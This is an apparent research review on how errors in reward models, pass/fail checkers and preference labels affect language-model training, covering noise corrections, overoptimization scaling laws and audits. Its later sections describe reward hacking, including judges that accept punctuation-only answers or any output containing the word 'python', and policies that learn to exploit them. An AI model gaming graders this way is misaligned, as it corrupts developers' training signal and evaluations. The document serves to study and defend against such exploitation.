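With many prompts, the covariance must be computed within each prompt and then averaged, because training doesn't change which prompts arrive. Pooling responses across prompts can be badly misleading. Suppose an easy prompt has answers worth 0.9 and 0.8, which the judge scores 0.8 and 0.9, and a hard prompt has answers worth 0.2 and 0.1, which it scores 0.1 and 0.2. The pooled correlation is 0.96 because the judge gives higher scores to answers on the easy prompt. But within each prompt it scores the worse answer higher, so reweighting toward higher-scored answers lowers J.

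The condition gives the direction at one value of λ. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves that, for a jump of any size, the true gain equals the covariance of r and the ratio π_λ/π₀ under the starting policy. This ratio grows exponentially with the score, so a rare response with a very high score can outweigh all the others.

### Judges that rank responses correctly

The covariance has another form that shows which mistakes matter. If y and y′ are two independent responses from the current policy,

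Cov(r, r̂) = ½ × the average of [r(y) − r(y′)] × [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)].

A pair that the judge ranks correctly adds to the covariance, and a pair it ranks wrongly subtracts from it. Each pair's contribution is proportional to how often the pair occurs, the gap between its true rewards and the gap between its scores.

If the judge never reverses a pair, no term is negative. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a reward rank-preserving if a higher r always comes with a higher r̂. They prove that exponential reweighting by such a reward improves on the starting policy at any strength, provided the starting policy gives every response nonzero probability and the responses are not all equally good. The judge's scores can therefore be far from the true ones, as long as they put the responses in the right order.

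Rank preservation is close to necessary for a guarantee that covers every starting policy. If the judge reverses even one pair, a policy that gives only those two responses has a negative covariance, and reweighting makes that policy worse.

The guarantee also depends on the form of the update. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) cites a result by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is safe against all possible policy changes only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks them correctly. But if a policy switches from giving the worst and best responses equally often to always giving the middle one, Ĵ rises from 1.5 to 2 while J falls from 1.5 to 1. Exponential reweighting would never make that change, but a neural network that only approximates the reweighting might.

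Nishimori and colleagues also show how noisy labels can still produce a rank-preserving reward by using symmetric losses, where the loss on a label and the loss on its reverse add up to a constant K. If labels flip at rate ε, the expected loss is (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss plus εK, so the same reward model minimises both. The result assumes unlimited data covering every pair, clean majority preferences that agree with r, and noise that doesn't depend on the responses. A length bias violates the last assumption, and Nishimori and colleagues name response-dependent noise as a limitation.

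For a given starting policy, a weaker condition than rank preservation is enough. *Steered Not Stirred* proves that reweighting by a score leaves the mix of responses at each score unchanged, so only the average true reward at each score matters. If that average never decreases as the score rises, J never falls at any strength, even if the judge misranks many individual pairs. In principle, a developer could check this once for each prompt using the starting policy's responses, but that policy may produce almost no responses at the highest scores.

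### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is useless, B is good, and C is useless but exploits a flaw in the judge. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the judge scores them 0, 1 and 2. The starting policy gives A 90% of the time, B 9.9% and C 0.1%.

By the usual measures, the judge looks excellent on the starting policy's answers. Its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the true rewards and a mean squared error of 0.004. Among pairs with different true rewards, it ranks 99.9% correctly. Reweighting by its scores gives:

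| Strength λ | A | B | C | Proxy Ĵ | True J | Covariance | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.089 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.229 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.174 | 99.2% |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.434 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.218 | 94.3% |
| 3 | 0.273 | 0.604 | 0.123 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.091 | 69.0% |
| 3.4 | 0.189 | 0.623 | 0.188 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.000 | 50% |
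| 4 | 0.097 | 0.582 | 0.321 | 1.22 | 0.58 | −0.130 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.196 | 0.799 | 1.79 | 0.20 | −0.156 | 0.5% |

The proxy score rises throughout. The true objective climbs from 0.10 to 0.62 at a strength of 3.4, then falls to about 0.20 at a strength of 6 and returns to 0.10 at 6.8.

In this example, the covariance equals B's share times the difference between the shares of A and C. At first, reweighting mostly replaces A with B, which is an improvement. Once C is more common than A, reweighting mostly replaces B with C. The judge gives the same three scores throughout, but its ranking accuracy on the current policy's answers falls from 99.9% to 0.5%.

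Strengths add up over rounds if each round starts from the previous policy and the judge stays the same. With three rounds at a strength of 2 each, J rises from 0.10 to 0.43, then to 0.58, then falls to 0.20. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would see two real improvements and no sign of the third round's loss.

A mixture update behaves differently with the same judge. The greedy candidate always gives C, so a step of size α towards it lowers J by 0.099α straight away. Whether a proxy gain is a true gain therefore depends on both the update rule and the judge.

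The error bound is loose here. At λ = 1, the proxy gain is 0.14, the spread of e is 2 and the total variation is 0.135, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.13. But J rises by 0.13, because most of the probability goes to B, which the judge scores correctly.

Errors on common answers affect the true reward differently from errors on rare ones. Wahi compares two flawed judges on the same five outputs, where the starting policy's true reward is 0.31. The first judge overrates two rare outputs, and exponential reweighting raises the true reward to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. The second overrates the most common output, and the true reward falls from the start. In both cases, the sign of the covariance under the starting policy matches the initial direction of change, at 0.10 for the first judge and −0.03 for the second. A check of ordinary answers would therefore detect the second judge's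 error but not the first's.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, for a class of methods including exponential reweighting, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. If the top 10% of responses by score are good, except for a bad band between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001%, the chosen response is good about 95% of the time for n = 50, 10% for n = 10,000 and nearly always for n = 1,000,000, so the true reward changes direction twice. It does change direction only once if the average true reward rises and then falls as the score increases, as it does with A, B and C.

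### Why accuracy on the starting policy's data is not enough

Measures such as mean squared error weight each response by how often the starting policy gives it, but training changes those weights. A random sample of 1,000 starting answers has a 37% chance of containing no C, even though C makes up 80% of the answers at a strength of 6.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove how a small error can become a large loss. They measure a policy by J minus KL(π ‖ π₀)/λ, and compare the policy trained on r̂ with the one that training on r would have produced. The shortfall is at most

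(λ/2) × coverage factor × variance of e.

The variance is computed over the distribution that the labelled responses were drawn from. To define the coverage factor, consider all the policies on a path from the one trained on r̂ to the one trained on r. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, across these policies and all responses, of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under that distribution.

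For the three answers at λ = 6, with labels from the starting policy, the variance of e is only 0.004. The coverage factor is about 799, because C's probability rises from 0.1% to 80%, so the bound is 9.6. The actual shortfall is 1.33. The bound is loose, but its form shows why no fixed level of accuracy is safe. The same variance would be harmless if optimization could at most double any response's probability.

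More labels from the same policy can be a very inefficient remedy. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a case with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates, where each label corrects the judge's score only for the output labelled. Suppose 1,000 bad outputs share a total probability of 0.001. Even with 1.8 million labels on the starting policy's outputs, there is at least a 95% chance that strong optimization still ends on bad outputs. If λ times the judge's margin in favour of bad outputs is 15, bad outputs make up over 97% of the final policy. If the labels instead come from a distribution designed to cover the outputs that optimization might favour, about 20,000 are enough for a 95% chance of correcting every bad output. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so both label counts are probably higher than would be needed in practice.

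*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the standard procedure may not converge to an optimal policy even with unlimited data, because the policy moves away from the responses used to train the reward model. If the reward model cannot represent r exactly, the best approximation for the starting policy's responses may be a poor one for a later policy's.

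Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same pattern. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under a base policy, and reward hacking as the breakdown of this correlation during optimization. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave like human drivers. The optimized policy blocks the on-ramps, which speeds up the highway but leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. They also use the correlation under the base policy and the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance between policies, to derive a lower bound on the true gain. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example much like the one with A, B and C, in which the worst of three outputs starts at 2% and has the highest proxy reward.

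Without any penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a tiny error can decide the outcome. If the judge scored C at 0.99, unlimited optimization would end with B every time and J = 1, but at 1.01 it would end with C and J = 0. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) studies such jumps in general and argues that a misspecified reward can cause a discontinuous change in the optimized policy.

### Errors that slow training, and errors that help

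Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A judge can rank every pair correctly but score all the likely responses almost equally, which makes the covariance positive but tiny. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that raises Ĵ fastest, is then slow. The time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance of r̂ to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

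They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. A reward model that scores the best response far above the rest but ranks every other pair wrongly has very low accuracy, yet it still directs training towards the best response.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact formula for a simpler method, which trains a policy to imitate only its successful attempts. If a proxy defines success, the true improvement in a given state, relative to what the true definition would have achieved, is

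correlation of the true and proxy advantages × ratio of their relative spreads.

Relative spread is the standard deviation of the action values divided by their average. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true values and 1.5 times their relative spread, it produces 1.2 times the improvement that the true values would. If the correlation is negative, a larger relative spread makes the loss bigger.

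Policy-gradient training is also less sensitive to errors on rare responses than exponential reweighting is. In the simplest model, each response has its own parameter, which grows at a rate proportional to the response's probability times its advantage. For the three answers, B's parameter initially grows 47 times as fast as C's. Under exponential reweighting, the log of C's probability relative to A's grows twice as fast as the log of B's relative to A's, however rare C is. C can still take over under policy gradient, but much later.

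Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that, for a limited time, errors on sufficiently improbable responses barely affect policy-gradient training. But the responses must be very improbable. For rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 2 and features of length 1, keeping the total variation below 0.1 for one unit of training time requires an initial probability below about 0.0000045. Each further unit of time divides that limit by about 22,000. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and a simple linear model of the policy.

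Some errors speed up improvement. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre response that is more common than the best one, and a judge that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score steers training away from it. Shang and colleagues designed ranking measures that count harmful errors more heavily. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

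## Measuring label noise and judging whether improvement survives it

Random label errors usually slow improvement without reversing it. They can reverse it when they are more common for some kinds of prompt or answer than for others. A single error rate is therefore not enough to judge a claim of improvement.

### Comparisons with random flips

The most favourable case is the random flip, which reverses each comparison with the same probability ε below one half. It multiplies a win rate's margin over 50% by 1 − 2ε, as it does for a single preference, so the margin keeps its sign. At ε = 0.2, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56%.

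The improvement guarantee for the ideal update in Direct Nash Optimization also holds under such flips. The flips change the score w_t to ε + (1 − 2ε)w_t, and the added constant ε cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The result is the noise-free update with η/(1 − 2ε) in place of η. At η = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the effective η is about 0.33. The larger η makes the step smaller, but the new policy still wins at least half of its true comparisons with the old one.

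The main drawback is the amount of data needed. A measured win rate of 60% is two standard errors above one half after 100 comparisons, but a measured rate of 56% needs about 280 comparisons to reach two standard errors.

Uneven flip rates are more dangerous, even if every rate is below one half. Suppose a new policy wins 60% of comparisons on coding prompts, where the labels are correct, and 30% on poetry prompts, where 40% of labels are flipped. With equal numbers of each, the true win rate is 45%. The measured win rate is 46% on poetry and 53% overall, so a worse policy appears to be an improvement.

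### Pass/fail rewards and Youden's index

Many developers train on pass/fail rewards, which are 1 if a checker accepts an answer and 0 if not. The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers for each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers pass, those two each get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each get −0.58.

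A checker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on the difference, known as Youden's index:

Y = TPR − FPR.

(This index is J in the paper.) A perfect checker has Y = 1, and one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often has Y = 0.

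Let p be the share of wrong answers to a prompt. The checker accepts a share q = TPR − Yp of all answers, and the standard deviation of the rewards is s = √(q(1 − q)). For a large group, the average advantages are:

- (TPR − q)/s = Yp/s for correct answers
- (FPR − q)/s = −Y(1 − p)/s for wrong answers

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for this prompt, z = log(p/(1 − p)). As z increases, the log-probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate 1 − p, and that of a correct answer at the rate −p. GRPO moves z in proportion to the average of the advantage times this rate, which works out to −p(1 − p)Y/s. Since p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of z,

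dp/dt = −k × (Y/s) × p²(1 − p)²,

where k is the learning rate and t counts training steps. Everything on the right except Y is positive, so there are three regimes:

- If Y is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards 0.
- If Y is zero, it has no average trend and only drifts with the randomness of sampling.
- If Y is negative, it rises towards 1.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first regime as "rate, not fate", because noise changes how fast p falls but not the value it approaches. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t². If it sometimes does, p falls in proportion to 1/t, so making p a hundred times smaller takes 100 times as long instead of ten times.

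The equation also requires some correct answers at the start. If p is exactly 1, it never changes.

### Coding experiments with synthetic noise

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and tested it on another 594. They treated the unit-test results as correct and flipped them at random at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight answers per group and no KL penalty. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

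| Youden's index | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The change in direction at zero matches the prediction. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so Rad and colleagues leave open whether they would reach the same final accuracy.

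At an index of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this with the 1/t² and 1/t rates, but those rates favour the setting with no false negatives, which did worse. The equation gives a better explanation. With 87% of answers wrong, Y/s is about 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives, so early learning should be more than twice as fast when the errors are all false negatives.

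These experiments used one model and one kind of task, and the flips were independent by design. The unit tests can miss errors, and the training software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit, which adds false negatives that are not random.

Tolerance for noise also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where the index is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

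### Correcting pass/fail rewards

If a developer knows the error rates, a simple formula removes the noise on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) replaces each reward r̃ with (r̃ − FPR)/Y, where Y = TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong answers exactly 0.

Rescaling has no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either divide by an estimate of the noise-free standard deviation or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division.

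Their improvement bound for uncorrected GRPO with noisy rewards takes this form for a single prompt:

true gain ≥ surrogate gain − 2 × |Y − s|/s × total variation.

The surrogate gain is the new policy's average advantage under the noisy rewards. It equals Y/s times the true gain, so for one prompt the two have the same sign whenever Y is positive, and no penalty is needed. The penalty matters across many prompts because dividing by s weights them unequally.

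With perfect rewards, this bound can never certify an improvement, because Y is then 1 and s is at most ½, so the penalty is at least as large as the largest possible surrogate gain. Oddly, moderate noise makes the bound more informative. With 20% errors in each direction and half the answers correct, the surrogate gain can be up to 1.2 times the total variation, while the penalty is 0.4 times the total variation.

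For corrected Dr. GRPO, the penalty is zero, and the surrogate gain equals the true gain if the error rates are right for every prompt. The experiments used one pair of rates for all prompts. Suppose an update gains 0.02 on easy prompts, where Y is 0.9, and loses 0.03 on equally common hard prompts, where Y is 0.5. True performance falls by 0.005, but the surrogate gain computed with a single pair of rates is positive.

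To estimate the rates, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the data and corrupted half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. They therefore measured the FPR on artificial mistakes, and a checker may accept the policy's own mistakes more often.

The corrected method scored higher in all their tests with Dr. GRPO:

| Model and task | Source of noise | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
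| Qwen3-0.6B, school mathematics | flips, FPR 0.4 and FNR 0.5 | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | flips, FPR 0.1 and FNR 0.2 | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics | AceMath-7B-RM reward model | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, coding | RM-Mistral-7B reward model | 9.0% | 10.5% |

FNR is the false negative rate, 1 − TPR. The table shows a selection of their settings.

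It is unclear how much of this comes from removing noise. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average already removes the FPR term, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/Y. That gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty but does not change which answers gain. Llama also scored higher with corrected rewards (71.0%) than with noise-free rewards (65.7%), which noise removal alone cannot explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A control run with uncorrected rewards and a smaller KL penalty would test the simpler explanation that the improvement comes from the reward's greater relative weight. The reported runs also used a single fixed random seed.

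They prove that under a KL penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. For a prompt the starting model solves half the time and a penalty weight of 1, accuracy settles at almost 100% with clean rewards, but at about 78% when 20% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect answers are misjudged. At the weight of 0.01 used in their experiments, however, their formula gives more than 99.99% even with the heaviest noise they tested. The accuracy losses they measured therefore probably reflect slow or unstable training rather than a lower end point.

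### Correcting preference labels

For preference pairs, the corresponding correction needs only the flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that ε is known and below one half. If L is the DPO loss for a pair as labelled and L_rev is the loss with the label reversed, their loss is

[(1 − ε)L − εL_rev]/(1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label.

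This guarantee limits how far the trained policy falls short of the optimal one. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simple log-linear policy, and a starting policy whose answers cover the relevant features. Flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the main error term by 1/(1 − 2ε), so reaching the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or about 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The theorem implies an improvement over the starting policy only if the limit is smaller than the starting policy's own shortfall.

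In practice ε is unknown, and Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out pairs. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, 0.1 worked best among values from 0.1 to 0.4. Random flips in the held-out labels do not change which candidate looks best on average, but a bias shared by the training and held-out labels does, because a policy that has learned the bias scores higher on labels that contain it.

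On a task of writing positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. On the dialogue data, without added noise, robust DPO raised the win rate of a Llama-2-7b model by 51.2% over its starting policy, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

In a later comparison, Nishimori and colleagues found almost no benefit from robust DPO, even though they gave it the true flip rate. At 40% flips, its win rate was 79.7% on the dialogue data and 55.2% on UltraFeedback, compared with 79.6% and 55.5% for ordinary DPO. One possible reason is that flips mainly shrink the score gaps that ordinary DPO learns. For a pair with a true preference probability of 0.9, the ideal score gap is 2.2. With 20% flips, the probability falls to 0.74 and the gap to 1.05, which still favours the better answer.

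The symmetric losses that Nishimori and colleagues propose can be used without knowing the flip rate, as long as it is below one half. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. The learned scores can recover the order of the responses, but not how much better one is than another.

Their experiments used Llama-3.2-3B trained on 20,000 pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and ten random seeds for generating answers. With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 82.1% on the dialogue data and 60.7% on UltraFeedback. Its lead over ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback was 5.2 points at 40% flips and 3.0 points with no added flips, so more than half of the 5.2-point lead may be unrelated to the added noise.

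Their noise model allows different flip rates depending on which answer is truly better. Their example is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. Those labels contain no information about quality, so no loss function can recover the true order from them. The example also violates the theorem's assumption that error rates are below one half, because this annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better.

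### A rare error that wins in the end

Rad and colleagues assume in their derivation that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally likely to pass. Without this assumption, a strongly positive index does not ensure lasting improvement.

Suppose correct answers pass 90% of the time and most wrong answers pass 10% of the time, but one rare kind of wrong answer passes 99% of the time. Correct answers start with a share of 0.5 and the rare kind with 0.0001. The average false positive rate is then 10.02%, and Youden's index is 0.80. Exponential reweighting by pass rate gives:

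| Strength λ | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong | Pass rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.99% | 0.01% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 88.6% | 0.79 |
| 12 | 99.93% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 90.0% | 0.00 |
| 50 | 98.2% | 0% | 1.8% | 90.2% | −0.09 |
| 80 | 78.9% | 0% | 21.1% | 91.9% | −0.09 |
| 95 | 49.2% | 0% | 50.8% | 94.6% | −0.09 |
| 120 | 9.3% | 0% | 90.7% | 98.2% | −0.09 |

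At strength λ, the rare kind of wrong answer has grown by a factor of e^(0.09λ) relative to correct answers. It starts 5,000 times rarer, so the two are equally common at λ = log(5,000)/0.09, or about 95. Accuracy is still above 98% at a strength of 50, so training looks sound for a long time. A strength of 95 is not extreme, because maximising the pass rate with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 corresponds to a strength of 100. GRPO may take much longer to reach this point, since policy-gradient methods raise the probability of rare answers more slowly.

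The index reaches zero at a strength of 12, exactly where accuracy peaks. Repeated measurement could in principle detect this, but only 0.07% of answers are wrong at that strength. A random sample of 1,000 answers has about a 52% chance of containing no wrong answers.

The same contrast appears in real training runs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models on arithmetic problems with a checker whose errors they controlled. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Training collapsed when the checker accepted any output containing the word "python", even though the initial false positive rate was very low. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

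In that experiment, the rare behaviour passed more often than honest attempts, which passed only as often as they succeeded. Correct answers always passed. When the word worked only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it.

### How to measure the noise

Published error rates are a poor substitute for an audit because they vary with the checker and its settings. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker. A language-model checker had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Subtracting both error rates from one gives an index of 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language-model checker. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways.

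An audit of a pass/fail checker can follow these steps:

1. Sample answers from the current policy, on the prompts used in training. Use many prompts with few answers each, because errors on the same prompt tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among eight answers to one prompt, at which 800 answers in groups of eight are worth only about 170 independent ones.
2. Obtain trusted labels from people who do not see the checker's verdict. More language-model judges add little, since nine leading ones provided only about two independent votes. The reference answers need checking too, because they are sometimes wrong or incomplete.
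3. Sort the answers by features the policy can change, such as length, format, language and method of solution, and by the difficulty of the prompt.
4. Estimate both error rates for each type, with confidence intervals. Estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points takes up to 385 independent answers.
5. Compare the pass rate of each type of wrong answer with that of correct answers to the same prompts. If a wrong type passes more often, it is a threat however rare it is. Also compare how often different methods pass with how often they are correct, to find behaviours like the "python" outputs.
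6. Repeat the audit as the policy changes.

If accepted and rejected answers are sampled in separate batches, the error rates in each batch must be converted to false positive and false negative rates. Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers, 5% of the accepted answers are wrong and 20% of the rejected ones are correct. Wrong answers then make up 3% + 32% = 35% of the total, and the checker accepts 3 of those 35 points, so the false positive rate is 8.6%. Correct answers make up the other 65%, and the checker rejects 8 of those 65 points, so the false negative rate is 12.3%. The index is 0.79.

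Breaking down error rates by problem difficulty can matter a great deal. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. Averaging these rates would make the training signal on hard problems look much stronger than it is.

For a judge that compares pairs, the audit counts how often the judge picks the worse answer in each type of pair. Asking the judge the same question twice measures only the random part of the error. If it flips a clear preference independently 20% of the time, its two verdicts agree 68% of the time. A judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict both times, so repeating the question doesn't reveal its bias.

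Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare errors. If a type of answer makes up 0.01% of the total, a 95% chance of finding at least one example requires sampling about 30,000 answers. It is more efficient to train a disposable copy of the policy well past the planned strength and audit its answers. In the example above, the rare type makes up 0.01% of answers at the start but 91% at a strength of 120.

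Error rates can change a lot between audits. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. Its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then passed, and learning stalled. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If it accepted 90% of correct answers in both cases, its index would fall from 0.58 to 0.07.

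## Recognising when training exploits the judge's flaws

An audit covers only the answers a policy gives now, and training can make a once-rare error common. Researchers study this by using a stronger model as the true objective, so they can measure the "true" score throughout training. In many of these experiments, the true score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Training past that peak is called overoptimization.

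### The 2022 scaling laws

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized policies against the proxies while recording the gold score.

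If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning with PPO: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then fit new data up to n = 60,000.

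Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy five times larger gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The labels contained no random flips, so label noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues also show that if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. The fall therefore requires a different kind of error, such as proxy scores that are far too high for a few answers.

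KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. PPO reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't carry over to the other.

Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score. Smaller models relied more on length. A length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

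### More labels raise the peak slowly

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward a given number of comparisons can buy. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

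where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The best of m random answers is about σ√(2 log m) above average, which is where the logarithm comes from.

At p = 1 and with no limit on K, the ceiling is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Doubling the 1,000-comparison ceiling would take about 8 trillion comparisons. The formula also helps set the size of the update, since a KL divergence much above log(pM) cannot raise the ceiling further.

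In their experiments, the gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. The pattern persisted when they drew the labels from a Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them.

These are the gains at the best stopping point, which Aouad and colleagues found using the gold score. A developer who sees only the proxy score doesn't know when to stop. The researchers also reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy rather than training a new one.

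### Answers without content that score well

Language-model judges have some flaws that no one would expect from a human grader. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, used as a judge, wrongly accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, at rates of up to 35%. Specialised reward models were more resistant but still accepted some answers with no content. Judges trained against these attacks had false positive rates near zero.

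Length and style are less absurd exploits, but their effects are harder to separate from quality. *FairJudge* (2026) lists answer order, length and formatting as influences that a judge should ignore. In the first round of Direct Nash Optimization, answers more than doubled in length, and the raw win rate rose while the length-controlled win rate fell.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still have these flaws. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on 471 mathematics problems with 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. The model it was fine-tuned from accepted them on only 13% and 37%, but was less accurate on ordinary answers, at 93.3% against 97.9% for the fine-tuned judge.

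When Lyu and colleagues trained policies on hard problems, the policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one of three. No policy exploited a third judge, xVerify, which accepted each of the 14 kinds of response on at most 0.4% of problems.

### Which flaw training amplifies first

A judge can have a dozen flaws, and training usually amplifies one of them before the others. Lyu and colleagues predict which one from its exposure, the number of rewards it is expected to earn per training step:

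exposure = answers per step × how often the policy gives this kind of answer × how often the judge accepts it.

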